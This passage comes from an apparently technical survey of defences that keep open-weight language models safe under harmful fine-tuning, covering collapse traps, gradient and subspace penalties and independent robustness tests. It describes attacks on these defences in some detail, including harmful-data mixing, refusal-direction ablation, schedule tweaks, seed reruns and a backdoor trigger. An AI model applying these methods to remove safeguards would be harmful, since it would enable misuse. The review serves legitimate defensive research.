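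R(θ) + λ C(θ − α∇L(θ))

where R is now the loss on both refusals and helpful answers. Like Booster, it simulates one harmful step, but then it measures how close the model has come to answering everything with "error". For a short step,

C(θ − αg) ≈ C(θ) − α gᵀ∇C

so training tries to make gᵀ∇C large. A step that lowers the harmful loss then lowers the collapse loss too.

Suppose the released model gives "error" a probability of 0.001 in an ordinary conversation, and each harmful step adds 2 to its log-odds. After one step the probability is still below 1%, too low for anyone to notice. After three steps it is about 29%, and after five about 96%. The example assumes the attack continues in the same direction, but CTRAP's training checks only the first step.

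CTRAP's objective also conflicts with creating a plateau in the harmful loss. The product gᵀ∇C grows with the length of the harmful gradient, so the objective favours a longer gradient, while Booster makes it shorter. An attacker facing CTRAP may therefore lower the harmful loss quickly, and the defence then depends entirely on whether the attacker's steps lead to collapse.

Yi and colleagues attacked Gemma2-9B by fine-tuning it on 100 to 500 harmful examples, using LoRA and AdamW for 20 passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The table shows harmful scores in percent.

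| Harmful examples | Ordinary training | Booster | NPO | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 13.9 | 2.5 |
| 300 | 43.8 | 47.1 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 60.8 | 50.1 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 66.9 | 61.0 | 11.3 |

In a sample answer after the attack, the model wrote "There are no" and then repeated "error" until the end. The average harmful score over the same five attack sizes fell from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B.

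These are large reductions, but the rise in the last two rows is concerning. If further harmful training always deepened the collapse, the score should have stayed near zero. Part of the score could come from the moderation model, which sometimes counts nonsense as harmful because it contains no refusal. But when Yi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by judging the answers without the questions, the score still rose from 0.5% at 300 examples to 7.1% at 500. All these attacks also used the same low learning rate, at which BECON had looked almost unbreakable too.

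CTRAP is sensitive to the size of the simulated step, α. In a test with 100 harmful examples, the harmful score was 2.2% at α = 0.1, but 12.2% at α = 0.01 and 10.8% at α = 0.5. Safety training took 2.8 times as long with CTRAP as without it.

### SEAM sets harmful and harmless learning against each other

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does not specify what the broken model should produce. Write g for the gradient of the harmful loss and b for the gradient of the loss on harmless instructions. SEAM minimizes their cosine similarity,

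cos(g, b) = gᵀb / (‖g‖‖b‖)

which is −1 when they point in exactly opposite directions. A short step along −g changes the harmless loss by about −η gᵀb. If g has length 2, b has length 1 and the cosine is −0.8, then gᵀb is −1.6. With η = 0.01, a harmful step lowers the harmful loss by 0.04 and raises the harmless loss by 0.016. The attacker makes progress and damages the model at the same time.

The full objective is

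−log L_layers + αR + β cos(g, b)

The first term raises the harmful loss, which Wang and colleagues compute at every layer and put through a logarithm, as RepNoise does. This is meant to lengthen the attack so that more damage accumulates. The second term is the loss on refusals. By default, α is 1 and β is 0.01. The exact gradient of the cosine requires second derivatives, so SEAM estimates it from differences between ordinary gradients, much as Booster does.

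In the main test, Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama2-7b on 1,000 harmful BeaverTails examples for 250 steps with AdamW. The table gives the average output of a harmfulness classifier and the average accuracy on four general benchmarks, both in percent. The figures for SEAM and the undefended model are averages over 20 runs.

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Accuracy, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Accuracy, SEAM |
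|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3 | 51.7 | 2.6 | 47.9 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5 | 50.6 | 3.1 | 42.7 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4 | 49.7 | 5.5 | 39.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 78.8 | 49.8 | 0.2 | 25.8 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5 | 50.2 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the defended model still wrote fluent refusals in the sample answers, but at 10⁻⁴ it produced strings of disconnected words. With slower training at 10⁻⁶, harmfulness was 9.9% and accuracy had fallen to 39.2% after 12,500 steps, and the model had still collapsed by 50,000 steps.

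Coupling the gradients seems to cause the collapse. When Wang and colleagues reduced β to 0.0001 and attacked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, harmfulness rose to 67.5% and accuracy stayed at 47.3%. Before any attack, SEAM lowered Llama2-7b's accuracy by less than a percentage point, but it lowered Llama3-8b's from 61.5% to 55.2%.

By the paper's criterion, an attack succeeds if harmfulness exceeds 10% while accuracy stays above 30%. None of the eleven main attacks on Llama2-7b succeeded, but some attacks in the additional tests did. Llama3-8b reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% accuracy at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and Llama3-3b reached 17.5% with 40.4% accuracy at 10⁻⁴. When SEAM's training covered seven categories of harm and the attack used the others, Llama2-7b reached 11.7% harmfulness with 49.7% accuracy at the lowest learning rate. These models were still far less harmful than undefended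 ones, but the attack settings had not been tuned against SEAM, so an attacker could presumably do better.

### An attacker who protects the model's abilities

The obvious response to a trap of this kind is to train on harmless data too. The attacker can minimize the harmful loss plus μ times the harmless loss, so the gradient becomes g + μb. With the gradients from the example above, a short step changes the two losses as follows:

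- The harmful loss changes by −η(4 − 1.6μ), so it falls if μ is below 2.5.
- The harmless loss changes by −η(μ − 1.6), so it falls if μ is above 1.6.

Any weight between 1.6 and 2.5 lets the attacker lower both losses. If the attacker mixes the data instead, the equivalent range is a harmful share of about 29% to 38%. Such a range exists unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, though it narrows as they get closer to doing so. Gradients change during training, so the range may shift or close, but the example shows why opposing gradients alone don't guarantee that harmful training destroys the model.

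Wang and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on Llama2-7b at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the harmless loss with a weight of 0.2 raised harmfulness from 3.1% to 9.4% and accuracy from 42.7% to 44.6%, both of which favour the attacker. Mixing 20% harmful examples into harmless instructions gave a harmfulness of 9.5% and an accuracy of 50.8%. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 76.6% on that mixture.

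SEAM held up well in these tests, but the tests may not have covered the most dangerous settings. In the example, a weight of 0.2 is far too small to protect the model's abilities, and a harmful share of 20% is too small to lower the harmful loss. Wang and colleagues did not report weights above 0.2 or harmful shares between 20% and 100%. The harmfulness scores also need checking, because the two tests gave almost identical sequences (5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4 in one, and 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5 in the other).

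CTRAP also did well against mixed data. When harmful examples made up 5% to 25% of a film-review dataset, Gemma2-9B's harmful score never exceeded 3.3% with CTRAP, but reached 28.4% with ordinary safety training. This test comes closer to hosted fine-tuning, where the user chooses the data but can't change the loss. In an open release, the attacker can also adjust the harmless loss throughout training, or check the model's general accuracy and change their approach when it starts to fall.

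Attackers can also avoid gradient descent altogether. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal and edits the weights to remove it. It succeeded on 98% of harmful requests with SEAM and 99% without. SEAM made little difference because this attack never follows the harmful gradient. A separate defence, which further trains the model on longer, more varied refusals, lowered the success rate to 36%.

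### An innocent user with a few harmful examples

Large collections of conversations often contain some harmful material, and a company that fine-tunes on its own customer messages may not have removed it. If a few such examples could trigger a collapse, the defence would also ruin the models of honest users.

The evidence for SEAM is reassuring. When harmful examples made up 1% of the data, accuracy after training was 51.2%, the same as for the undefended model. At 20% it was only 0.7 points lower. Accuracy rose and fell by a point or two without a clear trend as the harmful share grew, although Wang and colleagues describe a gradual loss of ability. After training on 2,000 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the SEAM model kept its general accuracy and wrongly refused 8% of safe requests in a separate test, compared with 16% before.

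Harmless data push the weights in the direction that repairs the damage, which protects innocent users but also helps an attacker who mixes such data with harmful examples. A trap that tolerates 20% harmful data for the sake of honest users needs another defence, such as firmer refusals, to stop an attacker who submits the same mixture. SEAM's low harmfulness score at 20% harmful data suggests that it has such a defence, which does not come from the collapse.

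The other two methods may be riskier for these users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that anyone fine-tuning a TAR model must keep hazardous text out of the data or accept poor performance. Yi and colleagues find that data mixing harmful and benign examples also activate CTRAP's trap, though more slowly. On three benign tasks with clean data, CTRAP's average accuracy was within a point of that of ordinary safety training, but this doesn't show how a model would perform after training on contaminated data. Someone able to add harmful examples to a company's data might even use the trap to ruin the company's model.

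### Is a ruined model much of a deterrent?

The best argument for deliberate collapse is that it doesn't require the harmful loss to stay high forever. An attacker who keeps training can usually lower a loss that has plateaued, but if a trap works, more training makes the result worse. SEAM's results on Llama2-7b fit this description over a wide range of learning rates, and it had little effect on ordinary use of the model.

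Wang and colleagues also tried to repair a collapsed model. They trained it for 50 passes over 10,000 examples, using harmless data, harmful data or both, but accuracy never rose above 25.8%. The difficulty of repair matters little when the weights are open, because the attacker can return to the original download. A failed run of 250 steps takes little compute, and the attacker can learn from it which settings to avoid.

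Collapse makes more sense in hosted fine-tuning, where each attempt costs the user money and a model that suddenly produces nonsense would alert the provider to a suspicious dataset. But the provider can also filter the data, reweight them as Antibody does or test the finished model, without risking an honest customer's work. Those options don't exist for an open release, where the collapse mechanism has to withstand an attacker who can try many mixtures of harmful and harmless data.

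## Holding the model to a safe direction, subspace or final state

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider can intervene while the model trains on the user's data. Most defences in this section add a training-loss penalty that grows as the model moves away from its safety-trained state. An attacker who holds the weights can leave the penalty out. LoX is the exception because it changes the weights before release.

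### The safety basin

Small random changes to a model's weights usually do little harm to its safety. Peng and colleagues described this in 2024. Let d₁ and d₂ be two random directions of length one, and let S be the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. They measured

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂)

for a range of values of α and β. The safety basin is the region around the safety-trained weights θ where S stays below a chosen threshold. Outside it, safety declines sharply.

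In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and larger models had larger basins. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate with 99% confidence that adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each weight leaves safety unchanged along more than 90% of random directions.

Attackers don't change a model's weights in random directions, though. Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction and found that the smallest move they tested along it destroyed every ability they measured. They also tested the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, and refusals collapsed quickly along it while mathematics and coding ability survived.

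The basin also depends on how researchers measure safety. In the earlier two-word example, the probability of a refusal can fall from 0.999 to 0.6 without changing the model's most likely answer, while the harmful loss drops from 6.9 to 0.9. Attack success can therefore look flat where the harmful loss is steep. Chen and colleagues find that the landscape becomes smooth when they measure likelihoods instead of right and wrong answers, but they argue that this threshold effect doesn't fully explain the basins.

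They also prove a bound that covers any fine-tuning, including an attack. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, and let p be the model's average safety score, between 0 and 1, under this noise. After training has moved the weights by a distance D, the average score is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With their values for Qwen2.5-7B, σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, the guarantee falls to one half once D reaches about 0.004. Yet the noise itself has a length of about 250 if it affects all of the model's roughly 7 billion weights. The model tolerates enormous random changes, but the guarantee against a deliberate change covers only a minute one.

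### Splitting an update into an allowed and a penalized part

Lisa, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, mixes in safety examples and adds a penalty on distance that keeps the weights close to those of the safe model. The penalty applies equally in all directions.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that some directions are safer than others. They subtract the weights of the base model, from before safety training, from those of the aligned model. The result, d, is the alignment direction. AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) splits every update u into a part along d and a part at right angles to it, u⊥, and minimizes

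task loss + λ‖u⊥‖²

Take a model with three weights, an alignment direction of (3, 4, 0) and an update of (1, 2, 2). Scaled to length one, the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the update extends 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along it. The two parts are

- (1.32, 1.76, 0), which AsFT allows at no cost
- (−0.32, 0.24, 2), which has a squared length of 4.16 and adds 4.16 to the loss when λ is 1.

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) makes a similar split after the user's training ends. It projects the LoRA updates onto a subspace derived from the alignment direction, so in this example it would keep (1.32, 1.76, 0) and discard the rest. Yang and colleagues suspect that such an abrupt change disrupts what the layers have learned together, so they apply a penalty throughout training instead.

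Their case for the alignment direction rests on what they call the narrow safety basin. Llama 2 stayed safe for changes up to 0.129 along the alignment direction but only 0.0099 along a direction obtained from harmful training, a 13-fold difference. In Gemma 2, the difference was about 67-fold. Harmful updates were also almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with an average cosine of 0.0006.

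This second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because with so many weights almost any update is nearly perpendicular to a given direction. The random updates in the same comparison had a cosine of 0.0085, so AsFT would penalize more than 99.99% of their squared length as well. Peng and colleagues' basin consists of such random directions, and most of them are safe. AsFT's penalty therefore covers the dangerous directions mainly because it covers nearly all directions, which makes it much like a distance penalty that exempts one direction.

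The exemption also applies in both directions, so an update of (−3, −4, 0) in the example would restore the base model, which has had no safety training, without any penalty. Unconstrained harmful training doesn't seem to take this route, but penalising all other routes could make it more likely to.

The paper also doesn't make clear how large the exemption is. If d is a single list of all the weight differences, only one direction is exempt. But the paper's formula applies the projection to weight matrices, and if d is a matrix too, every update in the span of its columns is exempt. For a square matrix of full rank, that would exempt every possible update, and the penalty would always be zero. The results show that AsFT restricts training in practice, so the actual calculation must differ from this reading.

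### How well AsFT worked

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows harmful scores for four benign tasks, followed by the averages, all in percent.

| | No defence | Lisa | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 48.00 | 5.60 | 11.20 | 6.00 |
| AG News | 17.60 | 16.80 | 5.60 | 4.00 |
| GSM8K | 56.00 | 16.00 | 36.00 | 14.40 |
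| AlpacaEval | 20.40 | 4.80 | 5.20 | 3.20 |
| Average harmful score | 35.50 | 10.80 | 14.50 | 6.90 |
| Average task accuracy | 63.10 | 63.02 | 62.19 | 65.63 |

AsFT has the lowest average harmful score and the highest average accuracy. On three of the four tasks, though, its harmful score is within two points of Lisa's, and on SST2 Lisa does slightly better. One would expect similar scores if most of the benefit came from limiting distance. All the scores in the table are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 test prompts, so the gap between AsFT and Safe LoRA on AG News may be a difference of four answers. AsFT did better relative to Safe LoRA when more of the data was harmful. With 20% harmful examples on AG News, its harmful score was 6.00%, compared with 20.00% for Safe LoRA and 46.80% with no defence.

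To check that the choice of direction matters, Yang and colleagues reversed the penalty so that it restricted only movement along the alignment direction. The harmful score stayed high however strong they made the penalty. But restricting any single direction out of billions should have little effect. A more informative control would exempt a random direction instead of the alignment direction, or exempt nothing. If either version worked as well as AsFT, the alignment direction would not be contributing anything.

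The AsFT paper also tests a version for cases where the base model is unavailable. This version estimates harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from them. Over five dataset sizes on AG News, it averaged a harmful score of 9.04%, compared with 3.20% for standard AsFT and 14.80% with no defence. Blocking the known harmful directions therefore reduced the score about half as much as standard AsFT, which blocks nearly all directions.

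### Keeping the refusal direction in place

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) constrain the model's activations instead of its weights. They calculate a refusal direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones and scaling the result to length one. Earlier work had found that strengthening an activation's component along this direction makes a model refuse, and removing that component makes it comply.

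The refusal direction in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 rotated during fine-tuning on reasoning problems and general dialogue. Most of the rotation happened in the first of ten passes, and it was consistently strong in the deeper layers. Du and colleagues suspect this rotation is one reason fine-tuning makes models less safe.

Their method, ProCon (from "projection constraint"), records how far each activation x extends along the original refusal direction r before training. It then adds

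|r·x_now − r·x_before|

to the loss, summed over all layers and all words in the training answers, with a weight that sets its strength. Suppose r is (0.6, 0.8) and an activation starts at (2, 1), so that r·x is 2. A move to (1.4, 0.2) lowers r·x to 1 and costs 1. A move of the same length to (2.8, 0.4) leaves r·x at 2 and costs nothing. ProCon therefore restricts one direction at each layer and leaves the others free, whereas AsFT restricts nearly all directions in weight space.

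A constraint strong enough to prevent much of the damage also hindered learning, so Du and colleagues developed a version that applies a strong constraint for several warm-up passes and then trains normally for ten more. They also tried adding 1,000 safety examples to the data. The table shows average harmfulness for Llama 2, rated by GPT-4o from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), after training on about 16,700 ordinary examples with and without 100 harmful ones. The original model scored 1.20.

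| Defence | Ordinary data | With 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Safe LoRA | 2.88 | 2.75 |
| Safety examples only | 2.51 | 3.10 |
| ProCon, light constraint throughout | 2.06 | 3.63 |
| ProCon, warm-up | 1.39 | 2.29 |
| ProCon, warm-up and safety examples | 1.44 | 1.61 |

With ordinary data, the constraint prevented most of the damage without reducing accuracy on the reasoning task. When the data included deliberately harmful examples, the light constraint barely helped, even though those examples made up only 0.6% of the data. The warm-up helped much more, but the best result also needed ten safety examples for every harmful one. That ratio would be hard for a provider to maintain if most of the dataset were harmful.

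In the warm-up experiment, the last ten passes had no constraint, so some of the protection must lie in the weights that the warm-up produced. Protection in the weights is closer to what a developer needs for an open release, but the warm-up used the same data as the later training, and the developer doesn't know what data an attacker will use.

Safe LoRA did worse here than in the AsFT tests. With ordinary data, it lowered accuracy on the reasoning task from 66.0% to 57.2% and left the model far more harmful than the original. Du and colleagues argue that the short classification tasks common in this literature are too easy, and the difference between the two sets of results supports their argument.

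### LoX strengthens safety training before release

LoX also starts from the difference between aligned and base weights, but it changes the released model. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, apply singular value decomposition to this difference, which breaks each matrix of changes ΔW into a sum of simple matrices ordered by size. They find the smallest number k of these components that, added to the base model, reproduces the aligned model's refusals. In their main test, six per matrix were enough. LoX (low-rank extrapolation) then adds these components a second time, multiplied by α:

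W_LoX = W_base + ΔW + α P_k(ΔW)

P_k(ΔW) is the sum of the k largest components. When α is 1.25, LoX makes these components 2.25 times as large. If a matrix had components of sizes 10, 3 and 1 and k were 1, LoX would change the sizes to 22.5, 3 and 1. The change requires no further training.

Perin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 65,600 examples, then fine-tuned it with and without LoX. For the fine-tuning, they took several of the datasets that Qi and colleagues had first used to break safety training. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

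| Fine-tuning data | Without LoX | With LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11 | 0 |
| Alpaca (instructions) | 32 | 9 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 52 | 7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 63 | 9 |
| 10 "obedient agent" dialogues | 84.3 | 42.3 |

GSM8K accuracy after fine-tuning was nearly the same with LoX (36.47%) as without it (37.07%). LoX requires only a few multiplications and greatly reduced attack success, except in the last row, where fine-tuning on ten dialogues with no harmful content still undid the safeguards on more than two fifths of requests.

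Perin and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to fine-tuning eroding a safety subspace, which is spanned by the largest components of ΔW. Their evidence is that the subspace's share of the total weight change always fell after fine-tuning. But that share can fall without any erosion. Suppose safety training moved the weights by 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it, for a total length of 5 and a share of 0.6. If fine-tuning adds 12 in a direction at right angles to both, the total length becomes 13 and the share falls to 0.23, although the part inside the subspace is still 3.

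They also report that LoX moves the model to a flatter region, where changes to the weights affect the attack success rate less. As with the safety basin, this does not establish that the harmful gradient is small. The evidence is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that LoX makes refusals more confident, so fine-tuning has to push the weights further before the model complies.

LoX also has a practical problem in open releases. Yang and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama and Qwen usually publish both base and aligned weights, which makes defences built on the difference between the two easy to apply. However, an attacker can also start from the public base weights, which have no safeguards to remove. LoX can make an aligned model harder to break by accident, but developers who want to hinder deliberate misuse with it would have to keep the base model private.

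### Safety directions also carry useful abilities

AsFT, Safe LoRA and LoX all assume that the difference between aligned and base weights mainly encodes safety. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this on five Llama and Qwen models. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the main directions of the aligned-base difference.

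The main directions made both kinds of update more effective than random directions did. In one comparison on Llama 3.2 1B that kept three quarters of the directions, harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.66 with the main directions and about 3.55 with random ones. The gap is small, but if the main directions protected safety, keeping only them should have made harmful training less effective.

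Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update in the main directions. Harmfulness and mathematical accuracy fell together. Accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They conclude that alignment training moves the weights in directions that matter for learning in general.

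This is a serious objection to Safe LoRA, which also projects an update after training has finished. It applies less directly to AsFT, whose penalty acts during training, so the optimizer can find useful changes that satisfy it. The AsFT results suggest that it often does. But if the alignment direction is no safer than others, AsFT's success is another reason to think that most of the protection comes from limiting how far the model moves.

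### Harmful training inside the limits

*Safety Anchor* challenges distance limits too. It argues that many defences fail because large models are redundant: many different weight settings produce much the same behaviour, so training can get around a restriction. The paper supports this with three stress tests on Llama 3.1 8B, each imposing a restriction and checking whether harmful training still succeeds.

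One test penalized the distance between the fine-tuned weights and the aligned weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Unrestricted training on film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, so a harmful model can be closer to the aligned model than a harmless fine-tuned one is. The distance could stay nearly constant because the weights can move around the aligned model without moving farther from it. If the displacements from the aligned weights at the two steps were at right angles, the two sets of fine-tuned weights would be about 1.26 apart.

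The test shows that a distance limit of 0.9 is too loose for this model. A tight enough limit would stop harmful training, since a model that can't change can't become harmful. The test also used a penalty weight of only 0.01, whereas AsFT used 1, although the two settings may not be directly comparable. It would be useful to know whether a limit tight enough to stop harmful training still lets the model learn benign tasks, but the test doesn't show this because the benign training had no penalty.

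Another test restricted representation drift. The harmful score rose from 12 to 59 between steps 120 and 480, while average drift stayed at about 35, well below its level in ordinary benign training. This undermines the assumption behind Vaccine that safety fails because activations move too far. The result is less of a problem for ProCon, which restricts movement in one chosen direction rather than total drift.

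The remaining test confined harmful training to a randomly chosen, narrow subspace of the weights. All eight attempts succeeded, with harmful scores above 65, and the resulting updates were almost perpendicular, with cosines below 0.01. This suggests that harmful behaviour can be reached through more than a few special directions, since random subspaces would usually have missed those.

Each "narrow" subspace still had about 1.4 million dimensions if the restriction applied to all of the model's linear layers, as in the paper's standard set-up. The accompanying proof is weaker than the experiment because it shows only that the harmful gradient inside a random subspace is almost never exactly zero, and a gradient too small to be useful would also be nonzero. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, such a subspace keeps on average only 1/4,096 of the gradient's squared length. The attacks may have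 succeeded anyway because AdamW largely compensates for small gradients.

These results are strong evidence against defences that block a short list of harmful directions, and they are consistent with the weaker performance of AsFT's alternative version. They are weaker evidence against AsFT itself, which leaves few directions free, and *Safety Anchor* tested neither AsFT nor ProCon. It did test Lisa, which had an average harmful score of 52.45%, compared with 10.80% in the AsFT tests. The models, harmful data and training settings all differed, so a distance penalty that works in one setting may fail badly in another.

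### Anchoring the final hidden state

If training can find a way around any restriction inside the model, a defence might do better to restrict the last point that every answer passes through. This is the final hidden state h, the list of activations after the final layer. The model computes the score of each possible next word as hᵀw, where w is a fixed list of numbers for that word. As long as h stays the same, so do the scores, even if earlier layers change.

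*Safety Anchor* therefore proposes Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR). The provider picks K harmful prompts as anchors and records the final hidden state h₀ that the aligned model produces at the end of each. During the user's fine-tuning, it minimizes

task loss + (λ/K) Σ ‖h(x_i) − h₀(x_i)‖²

where the sum runs over the anchor prompts x_i. By default there are eight anchors and λ is 50. If there were two anchors and training moved the hidden state of one by (0.1, 0.2), the squared distance would be 0.05, the average 0.025 and the penalty 1.25.

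The main test fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes on data that were 10% harmful. Averaged over four benign tasks, the harmful score was 5.68% with SBR and 70.70% with no defence. Booster and Vaccine did little better than no defence, and the best competing method, which constrains the first few words of answers, had a harmful score of 25.10%. Average accuracy on the tasks was 78.17% with SBR and 78.07% without it. When the harmful share of the data rose to 30%, the harmful score with SBR was 7.30% on Llama 3.1, 6.20% on Qwen2.5 and 10.30% on Gemma 1.1. SBR also remained effective over 50 passes, by which point the other defences in the comparison had failed.

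Even a single anchor reduced the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. According to the paper, this is because the aligned model represents harmful requests similarly. The hidden states of unseen harmful prompts were on average about 2.5 away from that of one anchor, a question about making a bomb, compared with 6.8 for film reviews. A change that makes the model comply with other harmful requests will therefore tend to move the anchor's hidden state too, which the penalty discourages.

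The choice of layer seems crucial. When the SBR penalty applied only to layer 2, the harmful score was 76.8%. It was still 55.9% at layer 30, but fell to 5.8% at layer 32, the last layer. With ProCon, however, Du and colleagues found that constraining only the last layer of Llama 2 left an attack success rate of 48.33%, while constraining all layers reduced it to 28.82%. SBR fixes the whole hidden state on harmful prompts, while ProCon fixes one component of it on the user's own training examples, so under ProCon the last layer can still change in many other ways.

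### Does redundancy threaten SBR too?

*Safety Anchor*'s argument against other defences also applies to its own. Each final hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so eight anchors fix 32,768 numbers, while the paper's fine-tuning set-up trains about 42 million parameters. To a first approximation, more than 99.9% of the directions in which training can move those parameters leave all eight anchors unchanged. The final layer is a bottleneck for any one prompt, but SBR constrains the final hidden states for only a handful of prompts, and an attacker cares about the others.

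SBR depends on the model continuing to treat the anchors and other harmful requests alike. The aligned model does this to begin with, but nothing in the loss enforces it. Harmful prompts still clustered around the anchor after fine-tuning with SBR, but the training data did little to push them apart. Data designed to separate the anchors from other harmful requests would be a harder test.

The backdoor test in *Safety Anchor* comes closest to this. Half of the harmful questions in the data had refusals as answers. The other half ended in a trigger word and had harmful answers, so the data rewarded the model for treating the two groups differently. With the trigger present, the harmful score was 65.68% with no defence and 4.70% with SBR. This is encouraging, because the undefended model learned the distinction easily and SBR prevented that. But the attack was a standard backdoor and did not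 target SBR's anchors. The harmful training examples and the test prompts also all came from BeaverTails, a dataset on which RepNoise had looked strong before it failed against questions from another.

SBR also directly constrains only the first word of each answer. The hidden state at the end of a prompt determines the scores for that word, but every later word has its own hidden state, which the penalty doesn't constrain. In the tests, preserving the start of a refusal nearly always preserved the rest, probably because the model had learned to finish refusals it began. Further training could weaken that tendency without moving the anchors.

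## What independent tests found

The teams that designed these defences also chose most of the attacks described so far, including the learning rate, the data and when training stopped. An attacker would choose these settings differently. Since late 2024, other researchers have repeated some of the original attacks with small changes and searched for the settings that do the most damage.

### The same attacks with small changes

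*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), first released in December 2024, was an early independent test. Qi had also led the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team downloaded the official RepNoise and TAR models and tested each defence only against the kind of attack its developers claimed it could resist.

Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise with its original code, data, training settings and harmfulness classifier, changing only the order of the training examples. The original code had fixed that order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At learning rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and 8 × 10⁻⁵, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. Turning shuffling off reproduced the published scores, which lay within the range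 of the five runs but came from an order that favoured the defence.

The team tested a newer version of TAR at the request of its designers. The team repeated three of the original attacks, each 1,000 steps long, with five random seeds. The designers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest accuracy across the five seeds exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

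The best run matters more than the average because an attacker can test each result and keep the one that worked. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time, a single test will miss it 80% of the time, but an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

Changing the training software also changed the results. The designers of both defences had written their own training programs. When Qi and colleagues used a standard program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the attacks became more reliable, and RepNoise was no better than having no defence. The programs differed in several ways, including which words counted towards the loss, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

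TAR's resistance to one of the original attacks depended on how the attack varied its learning rate. Many training runs use warm-up, which means starting with a tiny learning rate and raising it over the first steps. The attack sometimes failed with 30 steps of warm-up followed by a constant rate, but it succeeded consistently with 100 steps of warm-up followed by a gradual decrease.

In the attacks that TAR resisted, the gradient was extremely large during the first few steps and the loss shot up. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients caused large, damaging changes to the weights. But AdamW largely cancels out the size of a gradient, so it seems more likely that the loss surface bends sharply around the released weights and steps of ordinary length overshoot. On either explanation, this TAR model seems to sit in a steep, unstable region rather than on a plateau, and an attacker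 can cross that region by taking shorter steps at first.

The first public version of TAR had a weakness that could be exploited without any training. The model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in the standard format, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answers, accuracy rose above 45%. The standard test compares only the scores for the letters A to D as the next word, so it missed knowledge that the model could still express in sentences. The newer version didn't have this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

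### Recovery without harmful data

Qi and colleagues also trained both models on data with no harmful content. They argue that if a defence has removed some knowledge, unrelated training should not bring it back. Yet training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful requests. This happened both with dialogues that gave the assistant a new identity, like the "obedient agent" examples from 2023, and with ordinary instructions selected from Alpaca. The TAR model regained much of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions after training on the text that its designers had used to preserve harmless knowledge.

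For RepNoise, this is strong evidence that the ability was still in the weights. The TAR result is slightly less clear because WMDP covers precursors of hazardous knowledge, and harmless biology text might teach some of them. But new learning alone seems unlikely to explain such a large recovery.

The results also show a gap in the argument for plateaus. Where the gradient of a harmful loss is small, the gradient of a harmless loss can still be large. Harmless training can therefore move the weights off the plateau to a place where the model complies with harmful requests again or where harmful training works quickly.

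### How long defences last at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared many defences in February 2026. They ran relearning attacks with AdamW on versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and counted the steps until accuracy on the biosecurity questions passed 60%. The table gives averages over three runs. ELM and GradDiff are unlearning methods. Every attack listed at 510 steps ended below 60%, so 510 appears to be the maximum length of a run. The brackets give the accuracy those attacks reached.

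| Defence | Accuracy before attack | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
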